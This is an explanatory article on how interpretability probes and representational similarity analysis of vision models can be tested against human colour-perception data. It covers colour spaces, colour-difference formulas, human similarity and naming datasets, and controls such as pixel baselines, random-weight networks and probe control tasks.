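# Testing interpretability probes of vision models against human colour and visual perception

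## Colour spaces, vision models and probes

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what neural networks compute by examining their internal activity as well as their outputs. A vision model is a network that takes images as input, and its internal activity consists of layers of unlabelled numbers. To find out whether these numbers hold information about a property such as colour, researchers often train a probe, which is a small, usually linear model that predicts the property from the numbers. If the probe's predictions are accurate on new images, they conclude that the network represents the property. Researchers have used probes to predict colour, shape and visual similarity from the activity of vision models.

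A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with what the network has learned. The researcher picks the property, supplies the correct answers and fits the probe to them, so some of the structure in the result may come from the researcher. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The paper describes a similar result with the language model BERT. A simple probe sorted film reviews into positive and negative with some success using the activity of a version with random weights, which had learned nothing.

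Probes are best tested on cases where researchers know the right answer without using the probe. Human colour perception could provide such cases. Experimenters have measured for over a century which colours people can tell apart, which ones look alike and what people call them, and colour stimuli are easy to make. But these measurements describe human perception, and a network may organise colour differently.

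### Three cones, three dimensions

A light's spectrum can be recorded as 401 numbers, giving its power at every nanometre from 380 to 780. In daylight, the eye reduces these to three numbers, the responses of three types of receptor cell called the long-, medium- and short-wavelength cones. *Formulae for generating standard and individual human cone spectral sensitivities* (Stockman and Rider, 2023) puts the peak sensitivities of their pigments at about 552, 530 and 417 nanometres. A cone's response is the light's power at each wavelength multiplied by the cone's sensitivity there, summed over all wavelengths. The textbook chapter *Color Vision* writes this calculation as a table of three rows and 401 columns multiplied by the spectrum.

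A single cone cannot distinguish colours because its response depends only on how many photons it catches (Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick, 2001, *Cones and Color Vision*). A dim light at the wavelength it detects best can therefore have the same effect as a bright light at one it detects poorly. The visual system gets colour by comparing the responses of the three cone types. Two physically different lights that produce the same three responses look identical, so a pure yellow can match a mixture of red and green. Colour has three dimensions in the sense that most people can match nearly any colour by adjusting the strength of three lights, while people who lack one cone pigment need only two. Nerve cells behind the cones then recombine the signals. *Plasticity in perception* describes one channel that adds the responses of the long- and medium-wavelength cones and carries luminance, a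 second that contrasts long with medium, and a third that contrasts short with the other two.

People usually describe the three dimensions as lightness, hue and chroma. Lightness runs from black to white, hue distinguishes red from yellow, green or blue, and chroma is the distance from a grey of the same lightness. Hues form a circle even though red and violet lie at opposite ends of the spectrum, because purples, which no single wavelength produces, fill the gap between them.

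### Pixel values and CIELAB coordinates

Vision models normally receive colour as sRGB, the standard encoding for screens and the web. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, here scaled from 0 to 1. These values are instructions to a display, and they are not proportional to light. The CSS Working Group, which writes the colour specification for web pages, gives the rule for decoding a channel value c above 0.04045:

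linear light = ((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4

A pixel value of 0.5 therefore gives only about 21% of the channel's full light.

CIELAB, a colour space from 1976, is an attempt to describe what the light looks like. The conversion first undoes the sRGB curve, then turns the three linear values into X, Y and Z, a standard description of light for an average human observer in which Y is luminance. It divides each by the value for a reference white and applies a function f, which is a cube root except very near black:

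L* = 116 f(Y/Yₙ) − 16

a* = 500 [f(X/Xₙ) − f(Y/Yₙ)]

b* = 200 [f(Y/Yₙ) − f(Z/Zₙ)]

In CIELAB, L* is lightness, from 0 to 100. The a* axis runs from green (negative) to purplish red (positive), and the b* axis runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). Chroma is the distance from the grey axis, √(a*² + b*²), and hue is the angle around it. The designers wanted straight-line distance in this space to correspond to perceived colour difference.

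Unlike CIELAB distance, pixel distance isn't designed to match perceived colour difference. Going from pure red to pure yellow raises the green channel from 0 to 1, and going from yellow to green lowers the red channel from 1 to 0. These two steps are equally long in pixel values, but measure about 108 and 65 in CIELAB. CIELAB also has faults, notably among the blues, where a saturated colour turns visibly purple if its chroma is reduced while its CIELAB hue is held constant. A later colour-difference formula, CIEDE2000, corrects several of CIELAB's faults, but not this one. Researchers who compare a model with CIELAB are therefore using a stand-in for human judgements. Here, "reference structure" means either such a stand-in or the human data themselves.

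### From an image to an embedding

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, the embedding. In a vision transformer, a common design, the input image has a fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 values. The network cuts the image into small square patches and converts each patch into a vector. A stack of layers then updates each patch's vector using information from the others. Researchers keep one final vector for the whole image, either an average over the patches or the vector of an extra "class token" that is updated along with them. In the larger models this vector has around a thousand entries. If these entries are treated as coordinates, each image is a point in a space of around a thousand dimensions, and the pattern of distances among a set of such points is the model's representational geometry. A vision-language model, which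 answers in text about images, usually has such an encoder in front of a language model.

Colour experiments can use very plain images. In *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) chose colours in CIELAB, converted them to sRGB and fed uniform patches of each colour to more than 50 encoders. The patches differ only in colour, so any difference between two embeddings must come from colour.

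Training adjusts an encoder's initially random weights to reduce a measure of error, and the choice of measure affects how much colour information the embedding keeps. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) sorts eleven encoders into four training regimes. Class-supervised encoders learn to assign each photograph to a category, such as one of the thousand in ImageNet-1k. Colour helps them tell lemons from limes but is of little use for recognising chairs. Language-supervised encoders, such as CLIP and SigLIP, train alongside a text encoder on captioned images. Their error falls when an image's embedding is close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions, so colour matters where captions mention it.

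Self-distillation needs neither labels nor captions. In DINOv2, a "student" network receives one crop of a photograph and learns to reproduce the output of a "teacher" network for a different crop. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. Recipes of this type commonly also shift the colours of the crops at random, which somewhat favours discarding colour. Masked autoencoders (MAE), by contrast, learn to fill in the missing pixels of images with most patches hidden, so the training loss penalises errors in colour. These are reasons to expect differences between regimes, but as Igali and Shamoi point out, the public models also differ in data, size and training recipe, so a gap between two of them need not come from the regime.

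### Linear probes and representational similarity analysis

A linear probe takes an embedding x with d entries and computes a weighted sum:

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The researcher fits the weights w and the constant b on a set of training stimuli, typically by minimising the squared differences between the prediction ŷ and the true value y, and then scores the probe on stimuli left out of the training set. Lightness needs only one such sum. Hue is an angle, with 359° next to 1°, so a natural choice is to predict its sine and cosine with two sums. For colour names, the probe computes one sum per name and outputs the name with the largest sum. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the method for classification and found that the deeper the layer, the better a linear probe separated the classes.

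Researchers restrict the probe to a weighted sum because a more flexible probe could compute the property itself from whatever information about the image remains in the embedding. But even a linear probe with a thousand weights, trained on a few hundred colours, can usually fit any set of training labels perfectly, including random ones. This is why researchers score it on held-out stimuli and why *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends random-label controls.

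Representational similarity analysis (RSA) fits no weights. It compares distances in one system with distances in another over the same stimuli. For embeddings the usual measure is cosine distance:

d(x, y) = 1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

It is 0 when two vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. The lengths of the vectors do not matter.

The purest red, yellow, green and blue that sRGB can encode are enough to show the procedure. The CSS Working Group's conversion code gives their CIELAB coordinates as roughly (54, 81, 70), (98, −16, 93), (88, −79, 81) and (30, 68, −112). The reference table consists of the straight-line distances between these points.

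| CIELAB distance | Red | Yellow | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 108 | 164 | 184 |
| Yellow | | 0 | 65 | 232 |
| Green | | | 0 | 250 |
| Blue | | | | 0 |

The second table would normally come from an encoder, but for simplicity this example uses the pixel values as the "embedding": (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

| Cosine distance, pixel values | Red | Yellow | Green | Blue |
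|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |
| Yellow | | 0 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Green | | | 0 | 1 |
| Blue | | | | 0 |

Each table is symmetrical, so the six numbers above the diagonal are enough. The next step replaces them with their ranks, because the two tables use different units and only the order should count. In CIELAB, the order from closest to farthest is yellow–green, red–yellow, red–green, red–blue, yellow–blue, green–blue, with ranks 1 to 6. In the pixel distances, the first two of these pairs tie at rank 1.5 and the other four tie at 4.5. Spearman's correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks, is 0.83.

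That is a high score for three numbers that no network has processed, so a comparison with a colour space needs a baseline. Six pairs are also very few, whereas Igali and Shamoi use 330 standard colour samples, which give 54,285 pairs.

### A sound method and a human-like model

A comparison of this sort conflates whether the method is sound with whether the model is human-like. A sound probe or RSA recovers structure that is present in a network's activity, but the model is human-like in this respect only if that activity contains the structure of human colour perception. A method that found the human hue circle in every network would be useless, since a sound method should show a mismatch when a network organises colour differently from humans.

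A failed match could therefore be due to the model or the method, and the score alone does not settle which. The method can easily be at fault, as an example with pixel values shows. Three greys with pixel values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in every channel have CIELAB lightnesses of about 21, 53 and 82. The relationship is almost linear, so a linear probe would recover lightness from the pixel values with little error. But as vectors, all three greys point in the same direction, so every cosine distance between them is zero and RSA based on that distance finds no lightness.

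Igali and Shamoi compared vision encoders' embeddings with a reference built from human colour naming, once using flat patches and once using shaded spheres in the same colours. The smaller of their two CLIP encoders scored 0.40 on the patches and 0.56 on the spheres, while the larger MAE encoder scored 0.67 on both. With the same networks and human reference, switching from patches to spheres reduced the measured gap between these two encoders from 0.27 to 0.11.

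The stimuli can also limit a probe's score. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained small networks to pool the results of simulated studies and probed the networks for an intermediate quantity that the task required. On a different kind of data, the probe's R², the share of variance it explains, fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best score achievable from the input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe still recovered about four-fifths of what was recoverable beyond a simple baseline, so the drop alone did not show that the representation had broken down. *Excess Separability* (2026) summarises the consensus that a negative result from a linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly readable at the point where the researcher looked.

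Authors nonetheless often attribute a failed match to the model rather than the method. Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues (2023), in *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, found that the embeddings of several image networks predicted people's judgements of colour similarity poorly, and concluded that the networks do not represent colour as people do. Two other results support this conclusion. A simple algorithm built from wavelets, filters that respond to patterns at particular scales, predicted the same judgements better than any of the networks, even when it worked from RGB values, so their procedure can detect agreement where it exists. They also tested every layer of one network and found none that predicted the judgements well. These results make an unsound method less likely but do not rule it out. The wavelet embedding has 48 numbers and the main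 classification network's has 512, so a comparison that works on the small one could still miss colour information in the large one.

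## Human colour data used as reference

Researchers can compare a vision model with human data on colour discrimination, similarity or naming. No single colour space reproduces all three, so the choice of data affects what the comparison can show.

### Small differences

David MacAdam published the most influential map of colour discrimination in 1942. *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space* (Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues, 2026) describes his method. Observers matched colours by adjusting mixtures of primary lights along lines of different orientation, always at the same luminance. Their matches scattered around the target colour in roughly the shape of an ellipse. The ellipses changed in size and tilt from one target to the next, so a change that people notice easily near one colour can go unnoticed near another.

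Much of the later data serves industry, which needs to know whether a reproduced colour is close enough to satisfy a customer. Ehab and colleagues summarise two datasets for surface colours. BFD combines over 120 ellipses from 13 experiments, and RIT-DuPont contains 875 colour-difference pairs from 19 regions of CIELAB. Koenderink and colleagues class both as suprathreshold data, meaning the differences are small but larger than just noticeable.

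CIELAB grew out of attempts to find coordinates in which the ellipses become circles, and out of work on spacing Munsell chips evenly. It succeeded only in part. Later formulas, among them CMC and CIE94, corrected the way of computing distance within it. The current standard is CIEDE2000:

ΔE₀₀ = √[(ΔL′/S_L)² + (ΔC′/S_C)² + (ΔH′/S_H)² + R_T (ΔC′/S_C)(ΔH′/S_H)]

Here ΔL′, ΔC′ and ΔH′ are the differences in lightness, chroma and hue. Each S is a weight that shrinks the difference where people are less sensitive, and R_T tilts the ellipses in the blue region. The weight for chroma is S_C = 1 + 0.045 C̄′, where C̄′ is the mean chroma of the two colours. For example, moving 10 CIELAB units from grey towards yellow gives a ΔE₀₀ of about 8.2, while a 10-unit step between two strong yellows, from b* = 80 to b* = 90, gives only about 2.1.

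Even CIEDE2000 is based on fairly sparse data, mostly from flat slices of colour space. Koenderink and colleagues therefore measured colour differences in all three dimensions, using 35 reference colours and eight observers, including the four authors. Each observer saw a disc inside a ring of the reference colour and changed the disc's colour in one of 14 directions until it looked notably different in quality. The resulting colour change is about ten times as large as a threshold and corresponds to roughly 5 CIEDE2000 units.

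The observers disagreed on what counts as notable, and the typical diameter of their regions varied by a factor of about four. But they largely agreed on where the regions were larger or smaller, with a median correlation of 0.82 between observers. CIEDE2000 predicted the relative sizes well, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but its regions were too elongated, and the measured regions for greys were about three times larger than it predicted. A model that agrees with people could therefore score badly against CIEDE2000 where the formula doesn't match human judgements.

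### The HSV colour wheel in CIELAB

Many drawing programs offer a colour wheel based on HSV, which describes a colour by hue angle, saturation and value, all calculated directly from the pixel's RGB numbers. The six saturated corners of sRGB sit 60 degrees apart on this wheel, each with full saturation and full value. If HSV matched perception, the six steps between them would look equally large. The table gives each colour's CIELAB coordinates, from the same CSS conversion as before, and its straight-line distance to the next colour on the wheel.

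| Colour | HSV hue | L*, a*, b* | Distance to next colour | CIELAB hue step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0° | 54, 81, 70 | 108 | 59° |
| Yellow | 60° | 98, −16, 93 | 65 | 35° |
| Green | 120° | 88, −79, 81 | 100 | 62° |
| Cyan | 180° | 91, −51, −15 | 165 | 105° |
| Blue | 240° | 30, 68, −112 | 65 | 26° |
| Magenta | 300° | 60, 94, −61 | 131 | 74° |

The distances range from 65 to 165 with the reference white used in the CSS code, D50, a warm white common in printing. With D65, the white of sRGB displays, they range from 58 to 169. Part of the unevenness comes from lightness, since HSV gives all six colours the same value although their L* ranges from 30 for blue to 98 for yellow. The hue steps are also uneven.

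These distances are much larger than the differences CIELAB was built to predict, so they are only a rough guide to how different the colours look. Koenderink and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without relying on CIELAB. They found that the size of a notable difference varied markedly around a circle of hues inside the RGB cube. HSV is therefore a poor perceptual reference, and a probe that recovers HSV hue from an embedding has recovered a property of the pixel encoding.

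### Similarity ratings

Researchers ask people to rate how similar pairs of clearly different colours look. Thresholds do not measure this, so they cannot show whether orange looks more like red or more like green. The psychologist Gösta Ekman published a classic set of similarity ratings in 1954, covering 14 spectral hues, which are the colours of single wavelengths.

A much larger set comes from the groups of Masafumi Oizumi in Tokyo and Naotsugu Tsuchiya at Monash University. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) describes ratings of 93 colours, which form 4,278 pairs. Participants rated pairs from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different). The sample included 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness, and the researchers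 averaged the ratings within each group.

The average ratings from people with typical vision had a rank correlation of 0.71 with CIEDE2000, the standard colour-difference formula, and 0.60 with straight-line distance in RGB. The standard formula is therefore an imperfect substitute for human ratings, and RGB distance is only somewhat worse. The ratings of the typical and colour-blind groups correlated at only 0.57, so the colour-blind group's ratings matched the typical group's less closely than RGB distance did.

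Kawakita and colleagues also used an algorithm that matches the colours in two sets of ratings using only the distances between colours. It matched 7.5% of the colours correctly between the two human groups, compared with about 1% by chance, and 4.3% between people with typical vision and CIEDE2000. Two sets of judgements can therefore broadly agree while differing in much of the detail.

Averages also hide differences between individuals, and the ratings depend partly on how people approach the task. Ennis and Zaidi (2019), in *Geometrical structure of perceptual color space*, asked people to set the colour midway between two others. They checked the settings with Varignon's theorem, by which the midpoints of a quadrilateral's four sides form a parallelogram. The geometry depended on the mental representation people used when judging similarity. This is a reason to give a vision-language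 model the same instructions as people when comparing their colour ratings.

### A horseshoe and a ring

The choice of colours can also change the overall shape of the data. In *The ecological collapse of color*, Rostami (2026) tested whether human hue data form a closed ring using persistent homology, a method for finding holes in a set of points. Roughly, the method draws a disc around every point and gradually enlarges all the discs. If the points lie on a ring, the discs soon join up around a hole, which disappears only when they are large enough to cover it. A hole that persists over a wide range of disc sizes indicates a ring.

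Ekman's spectral hues formed an open horseshoe, with red and violet far apart at its ends, and had a ring score of 0.13. The full Munsell gamut, which includes the purples, formed a closed ring and scored 3.12.

The comparison is not entirely even because Ekman's data are similarity ratings, whereas the Munsell data are coordinates from a system that places hues in a circle by design, so the ring is partly a product of that system. Rostami presents the result as a consistency check rather than a discovery. It still matters for tests of models because, if the stimuli contain no purples, a model with human-like colour perception should have a horseshoe in its embeddings, and a missing ring is no evidence against the model.

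### Colour names

People also divide colours into named categories. *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* distinguishes between just-noticeable colour differences, larger visible ones, and those that often cross a category boundary. As the title states, category effects grow with the size of the difference. Similarity ratings of very different colours may therefore reflect naming as well as appearance.

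The best-known naming data come from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 unwritten languages named 330 Munsell chips. Ten of the chips are black, white or grey, and the other 320 have the highest chroma available for their hue and lightness. The survey therefore covers the outer surface of the Munsell solid and its grey axis, but not the muted colours in between. Igali and Shamoi point out that researchers usually reduce such data to one hard label per chip, which ignores that a colour near a boundary may belong partly to two categories.

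COLIBRI is an attempt to keep this information. In *COLIBRI Fuzzy Model*, Shamoi, Toganas and colleagues (2025) ran preliminary experiments to find hues, saturations and intensities that people could distinguish. They then asked a larger sample to categorise colours, and fitted curves that give each colour a degree of membership between 0 and 1 in each category. The sample size is 2,496 in the abstract and in Igali and Shamoi, but 1,071 in the paper's list of contributions.

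The model has nine hue categories, three levels of saturation for chromatic colours and three levels of intensity. Together with black, white and three greys, these make 9 × 3 × 3 + 5 = 86 categories. A colour's membership in a combined category is the product of its separate memberships:

μ(h, s, i) = μ_H(h) × μ_S(s) × μ_I(i)

Suppose a colour has a membership of 0.6 in one hue category and 0.4 in the next, 1 in one level of saturation, and 0.5 in each of two levels of intensity. It then has memberships of 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 in four colour categories and zero in the other 82. Researchers can compare two colours' lists of 86 numbers just as they compare embeddings.

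COLIBRI's axes are based less on human perception than its boundaries are. Hue, saturation and intensity come from HSI, a relative of HSV. Shamoi and colleagues note that engineers designed HSI for computer graphics without direct perceptual studies. The product formula also puts the boundary between two hues at the same angle for dark and light colours. Language matters too, because Russian and Kazakh have separate basic words for dark and light blue, while English has one. The 330 survey chips sample the model sparsely, since they are the leading examples of only 50 of its 86 categories.

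### Why large differences are smaller than the sum of small ones

Brainard, in *Proximity matters*, warns that CIELAB is less secure for large differences than for small ones, because its use there assumes that a large difference is the sum of the small ones along the way. In a flat, or Euclidean, space, the way is a straight line. In a Riemannian space the local scale can vary from place to place, so the shortest path may curve, but the distance between two colours is still the length of that path. In both cases, if B lies on the shortest path from A to C, then

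d(A, B) + d(B, C) = d(A, C)

Colour scientists have long known that a flat space fails. *Mathematical Foundations in Visualization* (2019) describes an effect called hue superimportance, in which a circle of hues around grey has a perceived circumference of about 4π times its radius instead of the usual 2π. A Riemannian space can accommodate this. It cannot accommodate diminishing returns, where people judge the two halves of a difference to add up to more than the whole:

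d(A, B) + d(B, C) > d(A, C)

Roxana Bujack and colleagues at Los Alamos reported this effect for greys in a 2022 paper, *The non-Riemannian nature of perceptual color space*. As Brainard explains the experiment, people saw a reference grey and two others, and chose which of the two was more similar to the reference. Some differences were small and others large. The researchers fitted one model in which distances add up and another that passes distances through a curve before predicting the choice. The second model predicted held-out judgements substantially better, and its curve flattened at large distances.

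Brainard raises two caveats. The argument assumes that the shortest path between two greys runs through the greys in between, which is plausible but nobody had tested it. The researchers also collected the data online and pooled them across people, so the effect might hold for the group but not for each individual. The dissertation *Diminishing Returns in Color Perception* reports that a highly controlled in-person study confirmed the online result for greys. This makes poor experimental control an unlikely explanation, but leaves open whether the effect holds for each individual.

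Greys could also be a special case. In *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space*, Stark, Turton and Bujack repeated the experiment with 755 participants along one line from green to pink and another from blue to orange. They recruited only people who had taken part in the 2022 study and scored above chance. Diminishing returns appeared on both lines but at different strengths, and a curve fitted to one line predicted judgements on the other less well.

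This difference in strength matters for representational similarity analysis. If all large differences shrank along the same curve, their order would stay the same and a rank correlation would not change. But the shrinkage depends on the region of colour space, so two pairs of colours can swap places in the ranking, and using ranks does not fully solve the problem.

Distances between embeddings can show diminishing returns because of geometry alone. If three points lie on a circle of radius 1, each 60 degrees from the next, the straight-line distance between neighbouring points is 1, but the distance from the first to the third is 1.73 rather than 2. A model whose colours lie on a curve would therefore show some diminishing returns when researchers measure straight across it. The effect would count as human-like only if its size matched human data in each region of colour space.

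Because of diminishing returns, the group also changed its account of what hue, saturation and lightness are. In the 1920s the physicist Erwin Schrödinger tried to define all three from perceived distances alone, but his definitions relied on a line of neutral greys that he never defined. *The Geometry of Color in the Light of a Non-Riemannian Space* (Bujack, Stark and colleagues, 2025) defines a neutral grey as the colour closest to black among colours of equal lightness, a definition that works only if the metric is non-Riemannian. It also replaces Schrödinger's straight lines of constant hue with shortest paths, because changing a light's intensity can change its apparent hue. If the paper is right, a system whose colour distances exactly matched those of humans would also match human hue, saturation and lightness.

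Bujack concludes in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Research formalizes definitions essential to understanding color perception* (2026) that these qualities reflect the colour metric itself and do not come from culture or learning. This conclusion goes further than the mathematics, which derives the qualities from the metric but does not establish whether experience helped shape the metric.

A better formula may not produce a universal reference. *The origin of color categories*, a study of macaques that also analyses human data, found that CIELUV, CIELAB's sister space, is not perceptually uniform for the task it used. It suggests that a space uniform for small and large differences across many tasks may be unachievable, because the idea does not fit how the brain uses colour. For tests of models, it is therefore safer to choose human data that match the claim:

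| Data | Range over which they hold | Claim about a model that they can test |
|---|---|---|
| MacAdam's ellipses | Barely visible changes at constant luminance | It is most sensitive to colour changes in the same places and directions as people |
| BFD, RIT-DuPont and the CIEDE2000 formula | Small visible differences, mainly between surface colours | It ranks small differences as people do |
| Regions around 35 RGB colours | Notable differences of about 5 CIEDE2000 units, in three dimensions | Its sensitivity to lightness and colour varies across the RGB cube as it does in people |
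| Ekman's ratings | Large differences among 14 spectral hues | It orders these hues as people do and leaves the ends open |
| 93-colour ratings | Similar to very different colours, averaged over a group | Its overall pattern of distances resembles that of people with typical or red-green colour-blind vision |
| World Color Survey | Names for greys and high-chroma chips | Its category boundaries fall where speakers of a given language put them |
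| COLIBRI | Graded categories on HSI axes | It places borderline colours between categories |
| Three-colour comparisons | Small and large differences along the grey, green–pink and blue–orange lines | Its large distances fall short of the summed small steps by the same amount as in people |

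## What a match with a colour space can show

A vision model can score well against human colour data without having learned anything about colour from images. The input pixel values already resemble the human data to some degree, and even a network with random weights preserves much of this resemblance. A flexible fitting method can add structure that the model lacks, and a model trained on text may have learned the order of the hues from words. Researchers have controls for all of these possibilities, but some are easy to misread.

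### Pixel values and random weights

The six saturated corners of sRGB form 15 pairs. The straight-line distance between their pixel values is 1 for neighbours on the colour wheel, about 1.41 for colours two steps apart, and about 1.73 for opposite colours such as red and cyan. This crude scale has a Spearman correlation with CIELAB distance of 0.70 with a D50 reference white and 0.68 with D65. A score of 0.7 for an encoder on these six colours would therefore not be evidence of anything beyond what its input contains.

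The same problem affects larger sets of colours. On the 93 colours that Kawakita and colleagues used, RGB distance scores 0.60, so we can learn little about a network from its score unless it is well above that.

The remedy is to run the same analysis on the pixel values. For RSA, researchers replace each embedding with the colour's RGB values. For a linear probe, they train a second probe on those values. They could then learn something about the network from its margin over this baseline. A network can also score below the baseline, which suggests that it has distorted or discarded colour information.

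Hue cancellation is a classic test of human colour vision. An observer looks at a reddish light and adds green light until it looks neither red nor green. The amount of green added measures how red the light looked. Repeating this across the spectrum produces curves that vision scientists have treated as evidence for opponent channels, in which red competes with green and yellow with blue. *Psychophysics of Artificial Neural Networks Questions Classical Hue Cancellation Experiments* (2023) applies the procedure to an "identity network", which returns its input unchanged. The network's curves were very similar to the human ones whether the input was in RGB, cone responses or an opponent colour space. A network with human-like curves therefore need not have opponent channels, which is why the test needs this baseline.

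A network's architecture can also contribute to a match, because even a network with random weights tends to keep similar inputs close together. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed this for ResNets, a common type of image network, in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a relative of RSA that compares two tables of pairwise similarities and gives 1 for a perfect match. On 20 photographs, they compared the first layers of two random networks, which they had made by adding noise to every weight of a trained one. The random networks scored 0.99, higher than the 0.95 for a trained network and a fine-tuned version of it.

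The random networks scored so highly because both preserved the similarities among the photographs. To correct for this, Cui and colleagues estimated the part of each table that the input similarities predict, subtracted it, and compared what was left. The random pair's score fell to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72, so the trained pair scored higher, as one would expect.

The correction worked best near the input. In another experiment, the team tested how often similarity scores could distinguish pairs of trained networks from pairs with randomised weights. In the first of eight blocks of layers, ordinary RSA picked out 18% or 88% of the trained pairs, depending on how the team had randomised the weights. Corrected RSA picked out all of them. From the fourth block on, neither version picked out any.

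In colour studies, the equivalent control is to run the same stimuli through an untrained copy of the encoder. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) reports that trained networks contained units that one hue excited and another inhibited, while networks with random weights never did. Networks trained on CIELAB images developed nearly the same distribution of these units as networks trained on RGB images. This suggests that the units came from the content of the photographs rather than the colour format.

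### Partial correlation

Subtracting the baseline from the model's score is only a rough correction, because a model and the pixel values can match the human data on different pairs of colours. A partial rank correlation is more precise. It measures how well two tables of distances agree once the part that each shares with a third table has been removed. If m is the model, h the human reference and c the control, the formula is

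p = (ρ_mh − ρ_mc ρ_hc) / √[(1 − ρ_mc²)(1 − ρ_hc²)]

Suppose a model has a correlation of 0.60 with the human reference and 0.70 with pixel distance, and pixel distance has a correlation of 0.80 with the human reference. Then

p = (0.60 − 0.70 × 0.80) / √(0.51 × 0.36) = 0.04 / 0.43 ≈ 0.09

Almost nothing remains of the original 0.60, because the resemblance of both tables to pixel distance is enough to produce a correlation of 0.56.

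Igali and Shamoi used this formula with COLIBRI, the graded model of colour naming, as the human reference and CIEDE2000, a standard measure of colour difference, as the control. For shaded spheres, the correction lowered the score of OpenCLIP's large encoder from 0.44 to −0.03, and that of a large encoder trained on ImageNet-1k labels from 0.46 to 0.16. CIEDE2000 therefore accounted for all of the first encoder's match but only part of the second's. The larger masked autoencoder fell from 0.67 to 0.47 but stayed well ahead of the encoders trained in other ways.

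These corrected scores may still reflect pixel values. COLIBRI's hue, saturation and intensity come directly from RGB, so the part of COLIBRI that CIEDE2000 cannot explain may still be close to distances between RGB values. An encoder that had learned to reconstruct pixels might therefore score well. Repeating the calculation with RGB distance as the control would test this.

Partial correlation can also remove genuine agreement between a model and people. Human colour vision starts from the light that reaches the eye, so some of that agreement will follow the physical stimulus. A partial correlation near zero means that the control is enough to explain the match, but the network may still hold plenty of colour information.

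### Control tasks for probes

Researchers also have to check what a probe has learned by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a widely used check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activity of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Since these tags mean nothing, a probe can only learn them by memorising which word has which tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

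A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe was barely better at the real task but much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose to 16.6 points and accuracy on the real tags hardly changed.

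Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify there.

A colour version could give each Munsell chip a random hue and keep that hue for every image of the chip, whether flat or shaded. This only works if images of the same chip appear in both the training and the test set. As Hewitt and Liang point out, a probe can't do better than chance on the random tags of words missing from its training set. If a researcher holds out whole colours, the random task becomes impossible and selectivity adds almost nothing to the ordinary held-out score, which is already a strict test of memorisation.

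*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the design of these control tasks. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy is therefore to memorise each word's tag, which makes the control a rather trivial task, unlike natural language. Random hues have a similar fault. Real hue changes gradually from one colour to the next, so a probe could do badly on random hues just because they change abruptly.

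A pixel baseline is also necessary, even when selectivity is high. A probe trained on three RGB values can predict real hue quite well but has too few weights to memorise hundreds of random hues, so it would be very selective even though no network was involved.

Researchers can design a control task to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which internal states from a language model's written reasoning help it recover a correct answer. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. A probe that detected only position would do equally well with real and shuffled labels. All 50 main probes did better with the real labels.

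Lightness could play the same role in a colour study. Saturated yellow is much lighter than saturated blue, so a probe could distinguish these hues by lightness alone. Shuffling the hue labels among colours of similar lightness would show how much the probe depends on lightness.

### Fitting a shape to hue

Researchers often want to know what shape a property forms in a model's activity. For hue, the expected shape is a ring. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, introduced a method for comparing candidate shapes. The researcher defines each shape by stating how far apart any two labels should be. If hue runs from 0 to 1 and δ is the difference between two hues, the distances are

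circle: d = 2 sin(π × min(δ, 1 − δ))

semicircle: d = 2 sin(πδ / 2)

Consider two reddish hues at 0.05 and 0.95, on either side of the point where the scale starts again. They should be 0.62 apart on the circle and 1.98 apart on the semicircle. Supervised multidimensional scaling turns all these target distances into coordinates and then fits a linear map W from the model's activity x to the coordinates. This makes it a linear probe that predicts positions on a chosen shape. The researcher measures its error, called stress, on held-out stimuli:

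S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

The sums run over all pairs, and the shape with the lowest stress fits best.

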